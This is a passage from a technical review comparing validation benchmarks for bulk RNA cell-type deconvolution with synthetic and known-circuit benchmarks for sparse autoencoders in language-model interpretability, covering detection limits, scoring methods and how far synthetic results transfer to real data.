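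Their solution is to take, for each simulated sample, all the cells of a given type from a single patient. The cancer cells might come from one patient and the T cells from another, but neither group is an average over the whole dataset. Samples made this way varied about as much as real bulk samples. They are still not fully realistic, because combining cells from different patients removes any relationship between the cell types, such as the one in some tumours between the activity of the cancer cells and the number of immune cells.

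Simulating differences between patients had a large effect on the scores in Hu and Chikina's tests, which used eight tumour datasets and 100 simulated samples at a time. On data from head and neck cancer, all combinations of regression method and reference reached correlations between 0.98 and 1 when cells were chosen at random. Once the samples included differences between patients, every method became less accurate and the gaps between methods widened. Among the regression methods, non-negative least squares lost the most accuracy and MuSiC, which gives less weight to genes that vary between people, lost the least. BayesPrism, a Bayesian method that allows for several states within one cell type, came first on five of the eight datasets.

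### Mixing RNA: the DREAM Challenge

In a DREAM Challenge, teams submit algorithms for the same task, and the organizers score them on data that the teams have not seen. *Community assessment of methods to deconvolve cellular composition from bulk gene expression* (White, de Reyniès and colleagues, 2024) describes one such contest for tumour samples. The organizers obtained immune cells from healthy donors. They took cancer cells, fibroblasts (which build connective tissue) and the cells that line blood vessels from laboratory cell lines. They extracted the RNA of each type, mixed it in set proportions to make 96 in vitro mixtures, and sequenced them. They made another 140 mixtures in silico by sequencing the purified samples separately and calculating weighted sums of the results.

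Some of the mixtures had proportions like those of real tumours. Others were designed to expose confusion between related cells by including a large share of one cell type, usually 20% to 35%, and none of a close relative. For example, a mixture might contain many naive CD4 T cells, which have not yet met their target, but no memory CD4 T cells, which have. A method that cannot tell them apart will report memory cells that are not there. All the mixtures also contained RNA from breast or colon cancer cells, which acted as contamination and whose share the methods did not have to estimate.

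The contest avoided the circularity of the 2020 benchmark. Teams trained their methods on public profiles of purified cells, and the organizers withheld the profiles of the cells used in the mixtures. Teams submitted packaged programs for the organizers to run on the hidden data. Each team had three attempts and saw its scores after each one, so it could have tuned its method to the test. White and colleagues therefore based most of their analysis on first attempts.

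White and colleagues evaluated 22 contributed methods and six published ones, including CIBERSORT and its successor CIBERSORTx, which corrects for technical differences between the reference and the mixture. In the coarse contest, the methods estimated the proportions of eight broad groups, such as B cells and CD8 T cells. The fine contest divided these groups into 14 narrower types. For each cell type, they calculated the correlation between estimated and true proportions across the samples in each dataset, then averaged the correlations over cell types and datasets.

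The median score was 0.75 for coarse types and 0.61 for fine ones. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation the estimates account for, about 56% at 0.75 and 37% at 0.61. CIBERSORTx did best on the coarse types, with 0.90. Aginome-XMU, a neural network trained on simulated mixtures, did best on the fine types, with 0.76. A quarter of the methods in the coarse contest scored below 0.43.

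Accuracy also depended heavily on the cell type. Neutrophils, a common white blood cell with a distinctive profile, were the easiest to estimate, and 18 of the 28 methods did so with a correlation of at least 0.90. The best correlation for memory CD4 T cells was 0.62. Only one published method, xCell, distinguished naive from memory CD8 T cells. Its correlation for the naive cells was 0.15, while the best contributed method reached 0.91. No method was best for every cell type, and combining all of them improved only slightly on the best one. The methods were better at comparing one cell type across samples than at comparing different cell types within a sample.

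Immune cells from healthy donors may differ from those inside a tumour, so White and colleagues also ran the methods on pseudobulk made from single-cell data on breast and colorectal tumours. For every cell type, at least one method had a correlation above 0.75. Most cell types were not consistently harder to estimate than in the healthy data, though natural killer cells were. White and colleagues caution that the tumour datasets lacked some cell types, which may have made closely related types easier to identify.

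Because the organizers mixed RNA, they knew its proportions well, but they also avoided the difficulty that cell types in real tissue contain different amounts of RNA. In the toy blood sample from the first section, 70% of the cells supplied only 56% of the RNA. The true proportions in the in vitro mixtures were shares of RNA, and the organizers switched off the corrections for RNA content in two of the published methods, EPIC and quanTIseq. A high score therefore shows that a method can recover shares of RNA, but the contest did not test the further step of converting them into shares of cells.

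The contest also didn't test reference-free deconvolution. White and colleagues focused on methods that use reference profiles or marker genes, because cancer researchers use those methods most. An SAE has neither, so the contest's scores are a poor guide to how well an SAE might perform.

### Spillover and detection limits

An average correlation does not show what kinds of mistakes a method makes. White and colleagues measured two kinds separately. The first is spillover, signal from one cell type that a method wrongly attributes to another. They gave each method samples of a single purified cell type and recorded its estimates for all the other types. To compare methods with different scales, they set a method's lowest estimate for a cell type to 0% and its highest to 100%. If a method's estimates for memory CD4 T cells range from 0 to 0.8 and it gives 0.2 for a sample of pure naive cells,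 the spillover from that sample is 25%.

The second error is missing a cell type that is present. A method's detection limit is the smallest amount of a component that it can distinguish from none. White and colleagues measured this limit with simulated spike-ins, adding a known amount of one cell type to a mixture of all the others. They used 49 levels between 0% and 40%, with ten mixtures at each level. They defined the detection limit as the lowest level for which the method's estimates, at that level and all higher ones, differed significantly from those at 0%.

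| Cell type | Median spillover across methods | Detection limit of the most sensitive method |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrophils | about 5% | about 0.2% |
| Monocytes | 8% | about 1% |
| Macrophages | 12% | 8% |
| Naive CD4 T cells | 15% | 6% |
| All CD4 T cells | 16% | 6% |
| Memory CD4 T cells | 21% | 22% |

None of the methods could reliably detect memory CD4 T cells even when they made up a fifth of a sample, whereas one cell in 500 was enough to detect neutrophils. This difference is hidden in the averages, with seven methods having a mean detection limit of 3% to 4% over the coarse types. A negative result from the same method on the same sample can therefore be informative for one cell type and almost worthless for another. An auditor who finds no deception latent in a model would need a detection limit for deception in particular, not an average over easier concepts.

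Even these limits are probably optimistic for a tumour. The spike-in mixtures contained no cancer cells, and the statistical test looked for an average difference between two groups of ten mixtures, which is easier to detect than a cell type in a single patient's sample.

In biology, "spike-in" can also mean synthetic RNA molecules that a laboratory adds to a sample in known amounts before sequencing. If twice as many molecules produce twice the reading, the instrument responds in proportion, as the deconvolution model requires. But the synthetic molecules do not belong to any cell type, so correct readings for them cannot show whether a method can distinguish monocytes from macrophages. Testing that requires adding cells, their RNA or their expression profiles. CIBERSORT was tested this way with added tumour content. The DREAM mixtures included cancer RNA, which tested whether the methods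 could estimate immune cells correctly in the presence of material they were not meant to identify. Interpretability researchers can read a network's activations exactly, so they have little use for a check on the instrument, but they do need a check on the decomposition.

### Mixing counted cells

In *Effective methods for bulk RNA-seq deconvolution using scnRNA-seq transcriptomes*, Avila Cobos, Najaf Panah and colleagues (2023) mixed whole cells from six human cell lines: three from breast cancers, two from blood cancers (one derived from monocytes and one from lymphocytes) and one of stem cells. They counted the cells and combined them into six mixtures. One breast cancer line made up 66% of the first mixture, while the stem cells made up at most 2% of any mixture. The team sequenced each line and each mixture in bulk, and also sequenced the mixtures cell by cell.

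The team checked the recorded proportions by measuring the mixtures again with single-cell sequencing and with flow cytometry, which identifies cells one at a time as they pass a laser. The recorded proportions had a correlation of 0.97 with flow cytometry and 0.96 with single-cell sequencing, but the two methods had a correlation of only 0.92 with each other. The team concluded that the recorded proportions were the most accurate and that each method added its own errors.

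They then estimated the proportions by ordinary least squares regression. With bulk profiles of the pure lines as the reference, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the cell counts. With profiles from the single-cell data, the correlation fell to 0.78 according to the main text, or 0.72 according to a figure legend, and the RMSE rose from 6 to 12 percentage points. The mixtures and the algorithm were the same, so the loss of accuracy came from the reference. For the five cancer lines, the single-cell profile had a correlation of only 0.53 to 0.66 with the bulk profile of the same line, and for the rare stem cells the correlation was 0.16.

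Pseudobulk benchmarks cannot reveal this loss if their mixtures and references come from the same single-cell data. Any distortion that single-cell sequencing introduces is then in both and cancels out. In practice, biologists apply a single-cell reference to a real bulk sample, where the distortion does not cancel.

DWLS, a weighted form of least squares, recovered much of the accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98 using the bulk profiles and 0.93 using the single-cell profiles. SQUID, the team's own method, raised the single-cell figure to 0.95 by converting the bulk readings to the scale of single-cell data before applying DWLS. It learns the conversion from samples sequenced both ways. All the existing methods in the comparison estimated the stem cells poorly.

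These correlations are not directly comparable with those from the DREAM Challenge, although they are higher. Avila Cobos and colleagues pooled all the lines, whose shares ranged from 0.5% to 66%, whereas White and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each cell type. Pooling widens the range of true values, which raises the correlation for the same size of error. For example, if the errors are unrelated to the true shares and have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the correlation is about 0.97 when the true shares have a standard deviation of 20 points, but about 0.71 when they have a standard deviation of 5 points.

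The mixtures were also simpler than a tumour, as the team acknowledges. Tumours often contain more than six cell types, and the subtypes in one patient's cancer tend to resemble each other more than cell lines from unrelated patients do. In other respects the design is more demanding than the DREAM Challenge. Methods are scored against the known share of cells from each line, so differences in RNA content between the lines can lower a method's score. Dai and colleagues recommend cell-line mixtures for semi-reference-based methods because a laboratory can record both the number of cells and the amount of RNA from each line.

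All these tests require pure components to mix. A biologist can grow a breast cancer line in a dish with no other cells, but nobody can obtain a single feature of a language model this way, so the closest equivalent is a mixture of artificial features.

### How reference-free methods did

Reference-free deconvolution performs very well on one dataset, GSE19830, which contains 11 mixtures of RNA from rat brain, liver and lung in known proportions, along with measurements of the pure tissues. Jaakkola and Elo ran eight methods on it, including three (Linseed, CDSeq and Deconf) that received only the mixed data and the number of parts. For all eight, the median gene's correlation between estimated and true expression across the three tissues was close to 1.

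Developers have often used this dataset to validate new methods, including Linseed. Jaakkola and Elo consider it the easiest of their four test sets. It contains only three tissues, brain, liver and lung, and their profiles are very different. The RNA came from the same donor, so no profile varied from sample to sample. Each tissue also has many marker genes, so the conditions are nearly ideal for a corner search.

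Jaakkola and Elo also made mixtures from two more realistic datasets. One had six types of blood cell from 20 people, and the other had six closely related kinds of T cell from 50 people. They could not match the outputs of the three reference-free methods to the known cell types in these mixtures, so they reported no scores for those methods on either dataset. An average of the published scores therefore leaves out the worst failures. On simulated data with five artificial cell types, Linseed and Deconf did well for all but the rarest type, which made up 6% of the mixtures on average.

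The matching can also make a successful result look better than it is. Jaakkola and Elo used the true proportions to label the parts that a reference-free method returned. In ambiguous cases, they chose the labels that gave the highest median gene correlation, which was also one of their measures of accuracy. Hu and Chikina likewise assigned each part to the cell type whose true proportions it correlated with best.

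A biologist with a real tissue sample doesn't know the true proportions and has to label the parts another way, for example with marker genes. Suppose a part follows the total number of immune cells, and T cells are the most common immune cells in the samples. A benchmark may label the part "T cells" and record a correlation of 0.7. The biologist might label it "monocytes" and draw the wrong conclusion. The benchmark score is thus the accuracy a user would get with ideal labels.

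Choosing the best match can also raise the score by chance. Over 11 samples, the correlation between two unrelated quantities has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the best of ten unrelated parts will have a correlation of roughly 0.5 with a given cell type on average. Over 100 samples, that average falls to about 0.15. Chance cannot explain correlations close to 1 on the rat data, but it could explain a modest score when there are few samples and many parts to choose from.

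Hu and Chikina tested two reference-free methods, Linseed and a reference-free version of CAM. Both did well on some datasets when cells were chosen at random. In the more realistic simulation, where samples included differences between patients, both ranked near the bottom on all eight datasets despite the advantage of ideal labels.

The blood example from the previous section shows how such differences cause errors in a corner search. The T-cell marker CD3D had readings of 7 and 3, which placed it at the true corner, (0.7, 0.3). If the second patient's T cells expressed only half as much CD3D, the readings would be 7 and 1.5, and the gene would move to (0.82, 0.18), beyond the true corner. A search for the outermost genes would take this point as the corner and estimate the wrong proportions. CD3D could also bias a reference-based method, but that method has profiles for many other genes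 that would still support the correct proportions.

According to Dai and colleagues, reference-free methods perform 15% to 25% worse than reference-based ones in cancer, but the size of this gap depends on how good the reference is. In Hu and Chikina's tests, the reference came from the same single-cell datasets as the mixtures, an advantage that a biologist with real bulk samples rarely has. The cell-line mixtures showed how much accuracy a reference-based method can lose without such a reference. The reference-free methods also had an advantage, because their labels were based on the true answer. It is hard to say which group gained more.

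SAEs are also reference-free, but they train on far more data than any of these benchmarks provided. Jaakkola and Elo tested whether more samples help, using up to 500 simulated ones, and found that accuracy improved for all the methods that received the true proportions. The evidence for reference-free methods is limited, because Deconf was the only one of the three that they could run on the larger sets. Its accuracy did not improve. Linseed ran into memory errors with more than 35 samples, and CDSeq would have needed several months to finish.

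## Do sparse autoencoders recover features built into synthetic activations?

Interpretability researchers generate synthetic activations by mixing directions they have chosen. They then train an SAE on the activations alone and compare its latents with those directions. As with pseudobulk, the data follow the equation that the method assumes, so a good result does not show that the equation describes a language model.

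### Making activations from known features

The generator first gives every feature a direction, usually at random. For each activation, it then decides which features are active and how strongly, and adds them up:

a = Σ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not, and cᵢ is its strength. Suppose f₁ is (1, 0) and f₂ is (0.6, 0.8). If feature 1 is active at strength 2 and feature 2 at strength 1, the activation is (2.6, 0.8). The researcher records the directions, which features were active, and their strengths, but gives the SAE only the activation.

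### Scoring recovery

The simplest way to score recovery is to match each true feature to the latent closest to it in direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle, and 0.8 means an angle of about 37 degrees. Researchers report either the average of these cosines or the share of features whose cosine is above a threshold such as 0.8.

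A large dictionary will score above zero by chance. The best cosine for a given feature averages about 0.35 with 3,200 random latents in 100 dimensions, and about 0.13 with 4,096 random latents in 768 dimensions. An average cosine of 0.4 would therefore be little better than chance in the first setting but well above it in the second.

The best-match score also lets one latent count for several features. Suppose two features are at right angles, one latent points midway between them, and a second latent is at right angles to both. The midway latent has a cosine of 0.71 with each feature, so the average best match is 0.71. A stricter score matches each latent to at most one feature, using the pairs with the highest total cosine. One feature is then paired with the midway latent and the other with the second latent, where the cosine is 0, so the average falls to 0.35.

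Both scores concern directions. To check whether a latent is active at the right times, researchers treat it as a detector for its best-matching feature. Precision is the share of the latent's activity that coincides with the feature, recall is the share of the feature's activity that coincides with the latent, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). In the absorption example from the second section, "starts with S" was present on 25% of tokens, but its latent was active on only 20%, because the "short" latent replaced it on the other 5%. The latent's direction matches the feature's exactly, with a cosine of 1, and its precision is also 1, but its recall is 0.8, so F1 is 0.89.

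Neither kind of score measures how accurately the SAE recovers the strength of each feature's activation. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example in which the SAE shrinks the activation of a feature that overlaps with others. The shrinkage is so large that a weaker feature appears to be the most active.

### Independent features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as features and activated about 20 at a time, each independently of the others. They trained four SAE designs that differ mainly in how they limit activity. TopK keeps the 20 largest latent values for each activation. BatchTopK keeps the largest values over a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary between activations. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka is the nested design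 from the second section. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the data. These settings can't be matched to a real model in the same way because the right values are unknown.

In the first version of the data, every feature was active on one sample in 160. In the second, the rates ranged from about one in 16 to one in 316,000, to mimic real text, where some concepts are far more common than others. The team counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

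| Design | Recovered, equal rates | Recovered, long-tailed rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 features) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal rates, the three designs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance. The data contained enough information to recover the features, since TopK found nearly all of them in data of the same kind. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on the number of active features, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK succeeded even though this limit didn't fit each sample exactly, as the true number of active features varied around 20 with a standard deviation of about 4.5.

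With long-tailed rates, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so this number alone could not distinguish the SAE that recovered 43% of the features from those that recovered fewer than 10%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent. Matryoshka found somewhat more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most frequent ones.

The training objective explains this pattern. If an SAE leaves out a feature, its average squared error rises roughly in proportion to how often the feature is active. In this experiment, missing the most common feature therefore raises the error about 20,000 times as much as missing the rarest. The most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most frequent 43% for about 99%, so learning the remaining 57% would reduce the error very little.

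SAEs therefore have a kind of detection limit for rare features. If a model had a deception feature that was active on one token in 100,000, an SAE could miss it and still explain almost as much of the variance.

### Features with hierarchy and correlation

Synthetic data with independent features lacks the dependence that causes absorption and hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built this dependence into SynthSAEBench, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They arranged 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where each parent has four children, down to three levels below the root. A child can be active only when its parent is, and its strength rises and falls with the parent's. At most one of a parent's four children is active at a time. The generator also adds weak correlations between features in general, and firing rates are again long-tailed. About 34 features are active at a time.

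They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they assume SAEs for language models also always have too few latents. They trained each SAE on 200 million samples. The designs were BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, the standard SAE with a sparsity penalty, and a matching-pursuit SAE. They set the average number of active latents (L0) at values from 15 to 45 and repeated every run with five random seeds.

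The best F1 was about 0.88, from a Matryoshka SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained a linear probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, using labels that recorded when the feature was active. The probes had a mean F1 of 0.974. They did better than the SAEs, as expected, because the SAEs had no labels. But their score also shows that the activations contain nearly all the information needed to tell when a feature is active, and that a linear readout can extract it.

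At higher L0, with more latents active, the SAEs detected more of each feature's activity but also produced more false positives. The best L0 also depends on the metric. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on the same benchmark and found that the match between latent and feature directions stayed high at high L0, while F1 in most designs peaked and then declined. Tuning an SAE for good directions may therefore produce latents that are active at the wrong times.

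The matching-pursuit SAE reconstructed the activations best of all the SAEs but recovered the features poorly. It picks the latent that overlaps most with the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what remains. If an early choice is wrong, a later latent that happens to point along the remainder can repair the reconstruction, whether or not its feature is present.

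Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this explanation by reducing the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which makes the features overlap more. As the overlap grew, the matching-pursuit SAE explained more of the variance, even though its directions matched the true features less closely and its F1 score fell. The other designs explained less of the variance.

### Checking the usual scores

SynthSAEBench can also test the scores that researchers use on real models, where the true features are unknown. Chanin did this for part of SAEBench, a standard collection of such scores. Besides the 35 trained SAEs, he included a perfect one, which a valid score should rank first. The perfect SAE's latents were the first 4,096 true features with their exact strengths.

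Sparse probing, one of the scores, measures how well a classifier can detect a concept from a few latents. It broadly agreed with true recovery. But at its standard setting of 16 latents, it could not separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. The classifier detected single features with more than 99% accuracy for almost every trained SAE, although the average cosine between matched latents and features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

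Another score, spurious correlation removal, failed more badly. It measures how well a researcher can remove a bias from a classifier by switching off the latents linked to that bias. At the standard setting, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When Chanin switched off 500 latents instead of 10, the rank correlation between this score and how well the directions matched was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. He recommends that researchers stop using the score.

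He could not check every score this way. In automated interpretability, a language model describes a latent from the text that activates it, and synthetic activations do not come from text.

### Why the two studies give different impressions

SAEs appear to barely work in the experiment that found 7–9% recovery and to almost work in the one that found an F1 of 0.88, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

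| | Korznikov and colleagues | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 3,200 in 100 | 16,384 in 768 |
| Latents | 3,200 | 4,096 |
| Features active at a time | about 20 | about 34 |
| Dependence between features | none | hierarchy and correlation |
| Average overlap with the closest other feature | about 0.37 | about 0.15 |
| What the score averages over | all features | all latents |

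The last row matters because the F1 in SynthSAEBench is an average over latents, each compared with the feature it matches best. At least 12,288 features have no latent of their own, so missing them does not lower the score. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had measured the share of all features recovered, as Korznikov and colleagues did, an SAE with 4,096 latents could not have scored above 25%.

Interference is also much stronger in the smaller experiment. If all strengths are 1, the typical disturbance to a reading along one feature's direction is the square root of the number of active features divided by the number of dimensions. That is √(20/100), or 0.45, in the smaller experiment and √(34/768), or 0.21, in the larger one. At 0.45, about 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would give a reading of 1 or more by chance, twice the number of active features. At 0.21, practically none would. But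 TopK recovered nearly all the directions despite this interference, so interference is not the whole explanation.

SynthSAEBench has no result for TopK because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not train a TopK autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues later ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench data. With 100 active latents, the average best cosine similarity was 0.83 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK. Matryoshka, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked first, came last with 0.38.

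The training settings may account for the reversal. Korznikov's team used the settings from its earlier experiment, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave Matryoshka an extra loss designed to revive dead latents. The two teams' SAEs may also have had different widths. An SAE with 4,096 latents cannot average 0.83 over all 16,384 features, because a latent that points equally at four perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.5 with each. Whatever the reason, the ranking of designs on this benchmark depends on how each team trains and scores them.

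The two studies agree that explained variance is a poor guide to recovery. This is their most secure finding because they used different generators, widths and scores.

### Does failure here predict failure on a real model?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test because its activations are constructed as sums of feature directions. They argue that an SAE design that fails even there is unlikely to work on a real language model, whose activations may not have this structure. They conclude that the problem lies in the SAEs and their training, and that the way language models represent concepts cannot explain every failure. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that a more realistic setting would only make the task harder.

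This reasoning works only if the synthetic task is easier than the real one in every way that matters. The results of Korznikov and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it is. Long-tailed rates are the more realistic of their two settings, and TopK did worse with them. But the other three designs improved from almost no recovery to 7–9%, presumably because very frequent features stand out.

Real models may also have less interference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that the overlap in their benchmark is about what a billion random features would produce in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. In a model with 6,000 dimensions or more, even ten trillion random features would overlap less than those in the benchmark. A trained network's directions are also not necessarily random. Shi and colleagues point out that training affects which features share space, and it might separate features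 that often occur together.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they do not know how many features a language model has, how strongly the features are correlated, how deep their hierarchies go, or how much their directions overlap, so they cannot say which simulation settings are realistic. They also warn of "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to simulate.

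In response, they varied the correlations, the firing rates and the depth of the hierarchy, and Matryoshka still recovered the features best while matching pursuit still gave the best reconstruction. But when they made the strength of each feature vary widely, the standard SAE found the best directions. The best design therefore depends on how much feature strengths vary, which nobody can measure in a language model without already knowing its features.

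They also point out that the benchmark reproduces several patterns from real models. For example, SAEs do worse than supervised probes, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost identically. This is the best evidence that the benchmark's settings are roughly realistic, but it is only moderately strong. The patterns are qualitative, other researchers had reported them before the benchmark existed, and different settings might reproduce them too.

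Success on synthetic activations doesn't predict performance on real ones any more reliably than failure does. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, TopK barely outperformed SAEs with randomly fixed components, and Korznikov and colleagues now call its lead on synthetic data an artifact of the simplified setup.

A synthetic result can transfer well when it depends on something that researchers can measure in the real model. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied why some SAEs have many dead latents. They traced the problem to activations with a large constant part. If a latent's direction points away from that constant part, its reading is so negative that no input can raise it above zero. They derived the share of latents that are dead in this way before training starts:

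Φ(−C/γ)

Here γ is the size of the average activation divided by the size of the variation around it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. C depends only on the number of samples and is about 4.26 for 100,000 of them. Almost no latents are dead at γ = 1, but the formula gives 39% dead at γ = 15, which is roughly the γ of the protein model AlphaFold3.

Synthetic activations with a chosen γ followed the curve closely. In 454 layers of real language, vision, protein and genomic models, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents that died this way. If the explanation is right, subtracting the average activation first should reduce these deaths, and in AlphaFold3 it cut the share of all latents that were dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. Simon and colleagues could check their prediction on real layers because they could calculate γ for each one, whereas nobody can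 calculate the number of true features in a real layer or the depth of their hierarchy.

### Networks with a known algorithm

Synthetic activations do not come from a network that computes anything, so a more realistic test uses a working network whose internal algorithm is known. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists two ways to make one: compiling a program directly into a network's weights, or training a network while forcing it to follow a chosen explanation.

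Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns short programs into transformers, so a researcher can read the role of each component from the source code. But the weights look nothing like those of a trained network. InterpBench therefore trains a second transformer to match the compiled one, as *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) explains. The training aligns parts of the new network with parts of the program and penalizes any contribution from the rest of the network. The new network has more natural weights and the same known circuit, the set of components that carry out the task.

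Later projects have extended this collection. *MIB* (2025) includes a six-layer network trained in the same way to identify the indirect object of a sentence, which lets researchers calculate the precision and recall of circuit-finding methods. The 2026 paper on circuit explainers adds written descriptions of 163 components in 84 circuits. Making more such networks is difficult. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) started from 30 further programs, but 21 of the trained transformers did not reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, and the benchmark includes only eight.

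These networks are of limited use for testing SAEs because their known ground truth specifies which components do what, while an SAE produces candidate directions within the activations. In their review of synthetic tests, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that InterpBench is not directly applicable to SAEs for this reason.

Board games allow a similar test on trained networks. A transformer that has learned to predict legal chess moves from game transcripts must keep track of the board, and the researcher knows where every piece is. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study of SAEs trained on such a network. The study's coverage score measures how well the best single latent detects each property of the board. The best SAEs scored 0.48, while linear probes scored 0.98. Reconstructing the board from all the latents that indicated a property with at least 95% precision gave a score of 0.85. The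 SAEs therefore captured much of the information about the board, but spread it over several latents per property.

The list of board properties is only a partial ground truth, because the network may also represent other things, such as plans. Some properties can also be predicted without any knowledge of the game. At an early layer, where probes found little information about the board, the reconstruction score was still 0.52. It fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded pieces that had not left their starting squares.

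*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a small model of ordinary language with known parts. It has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. In each MLP layer of the main version, only eight of 8,192 neurons can be active on a token, and each active neuron adds its own fixed vector to the output, so the output is exactly a sum of eight known vectors, as an SAE assumes. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Given a short description of a neuron, another language model predicted whether a text activated it with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

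The team trained an SAE on the output of the middle layer, with the correct numbers of total and active latents. Its reconstruction error was only 3.8%, but the average best cosine similarity between its latents and the true vectors was 0.465, an angle of about 62 degrees. Random latents would score about 0.24. In a network that had learned real language, an SAE again reconstructed the activations well but recovered the true vectors poorly.

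A transcoder did better, with an error of 1% and a cosine of 0.709. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts the layer's output from its input, so it learns the layer's computation as well as its output. The ranking was the same at other sparsity levels and with BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions.

However, the transcoder has an advantage in this comparison because it has exactly the same form as the layer: both multiply the input by a matrix, keep the eight largest positive results and multiply them by a second matrix. With the right weights, the transcoder could reproduce the layer perfectly. A deconvolution method has a similar advantage when its reference comes from the same single-cell data as the mixtures. The MLP layers of ordinary language models do not have this form, and the evidence from them is mixed. Shi and colleagues report that transcoders matched or beat SAEs at reconstruction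 for a given sparsity on GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, but did worse on all six layers tested in Gemma 2 2B.

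## How did deconvolution fare against independent measurements of tissue?

Nobody sets the proportions of cell types in a real tissue sample, so biologists have to measure them. They use an orthogonal assay, which measures the same quantity by a different physical or computational method and so makes different errors. If a deconvolution estimate based on RNA from ground-up tissue agrees with a cell count from a microscope, a shared mistake is an unlikely explanation. If they disagree, either one may be wrong, or they may be measuring different things.

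### What each assay counts

Flow cytometry requires cells that are separate from one another. The laboratory attaches fluorescent antibodies to chosen proteins on the cells and sends the cells past a laser one at a time, and the instrument counts those that glow in each colour. Blood is ideal because its cells are already separate, but the laboratory must first break solid tissue into single cells. *Systematic evaluation of transcriptomics-based deconvolution methods and references* (Nadel, Oliva and colleagues, 2021) explains that a small change in this step can greatly alter the measured proportions of cell types. Standard cell sorting also cannot count neurons, muscle cells or fat cells, because their shapes are too unusual, and it finds only the types for which someone chose a marker protein beforehand.

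Immunohistochemistry leaves the cells in place in the tissue. A technician cuts a thin slice and adds antibodies that stain a particular protein, and a person or a program counts the stained cells. In immunofluorescence, the antibodies carry a glowing dye instead. RNA imaging also works on slices, but its probes bind to the RNA of a chosen gene, and single molecules show up as dots. A program finds each nucleus, draws a boundary around it and classifies the cell by the dots inside. *Challenges and opportunities to computationally deconvolve heterogeneous tissue with varying cell sizes*, a review, calls drawing that boundary a key obstacle, especially for cells with complex shapes.

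Analysts can also count the cells of each type in single-cell sequencing data. According to the review, these counts are unreliable because breaking up the tissue loses some cell types more than others and only part of the sample is sequenced.

### Blood counts from Framingham

Nadel and colleagues scored 12 deconvolution tools against clinical blood counts, using 3,728 blood samples from the Framingham Heart Study that had both a count and gene expression data. The counts came from a machine that detects each cell by its effect on an electric current, and they separate neutrophils, lymphocytes and monocytes. The researchers ran every tool that accepts an outside reference with each of 10 references. They also tested the 12 tools on 300 pseudobulk mixtures and 12 laboratory mixtures of purified blood cells.

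With a suitable reference, several tools reached correlations above 0.9 with the blood counts. EPIC had the highest correlation, and GEDIT, another regression-based program, had the lowest error. CIBERSORT, DeconRNASeq and GEDIT had average errors below 15 percentage points and correlations above 0.6 on all four datasets in the study.

But tools also failed most often on the real samples. Nearly all made some of their largest errors there, and many pairings of tool and reference gave negative correlations. Three of the references predictably failed because they contained no neutrophils, which make up about 60% of the cells counted. DCQ, dtangle and SaVanT produced no good estimates with any reference. Nadel and colleagues suggest that purified cells are too uniform. Neutrophils differ with age and inflammation, and purification tends to discard immature or unusual ones, so a mixture of purified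 cells resembles the reference more closely than blood does.

The best scores also depend on a choice of reference that a biologist without a blood count could not make. For each tool and dataset, the comparison used whichever reference gave the highest correlation with the true proportions. The choice matters a lot, since one blood reference gave the most accurate results of all on the laboratory mixtures when paired with GEDIT but highly inaccurate ones when paired with DeconRNASeq. The Framingham counts also cover only three broad classes of blood cell, which are easy to tell apart. They cannot show whether any tool separates naive from memory T cells, which was the hard part of the DREAM Challenge.

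### Six methods on the prefrontal cortex

Brain tissue is harder to deconvolve, and its cells are harder to count. In *Benchmark of cellular deconvolution methods using a multi-assay dataset*, Huuki-Myers, Montgomery and colleagues (2025) took 19 blocks of dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, from 10 donors who had died without a neurological or psychiatric diagnosis. They cut neighbouring slices from each block for different assays. For bulk sequencing, they extracted RNA from whole cells, from nuclei alone and from the material around the nuclei, and prepared each extract in two ways. This gave 110 usable samples. As a reference, they used about 56,000 single nuclei that an earlier study had sequenced from the same blocks, a closer match to the samples than most biologists have.

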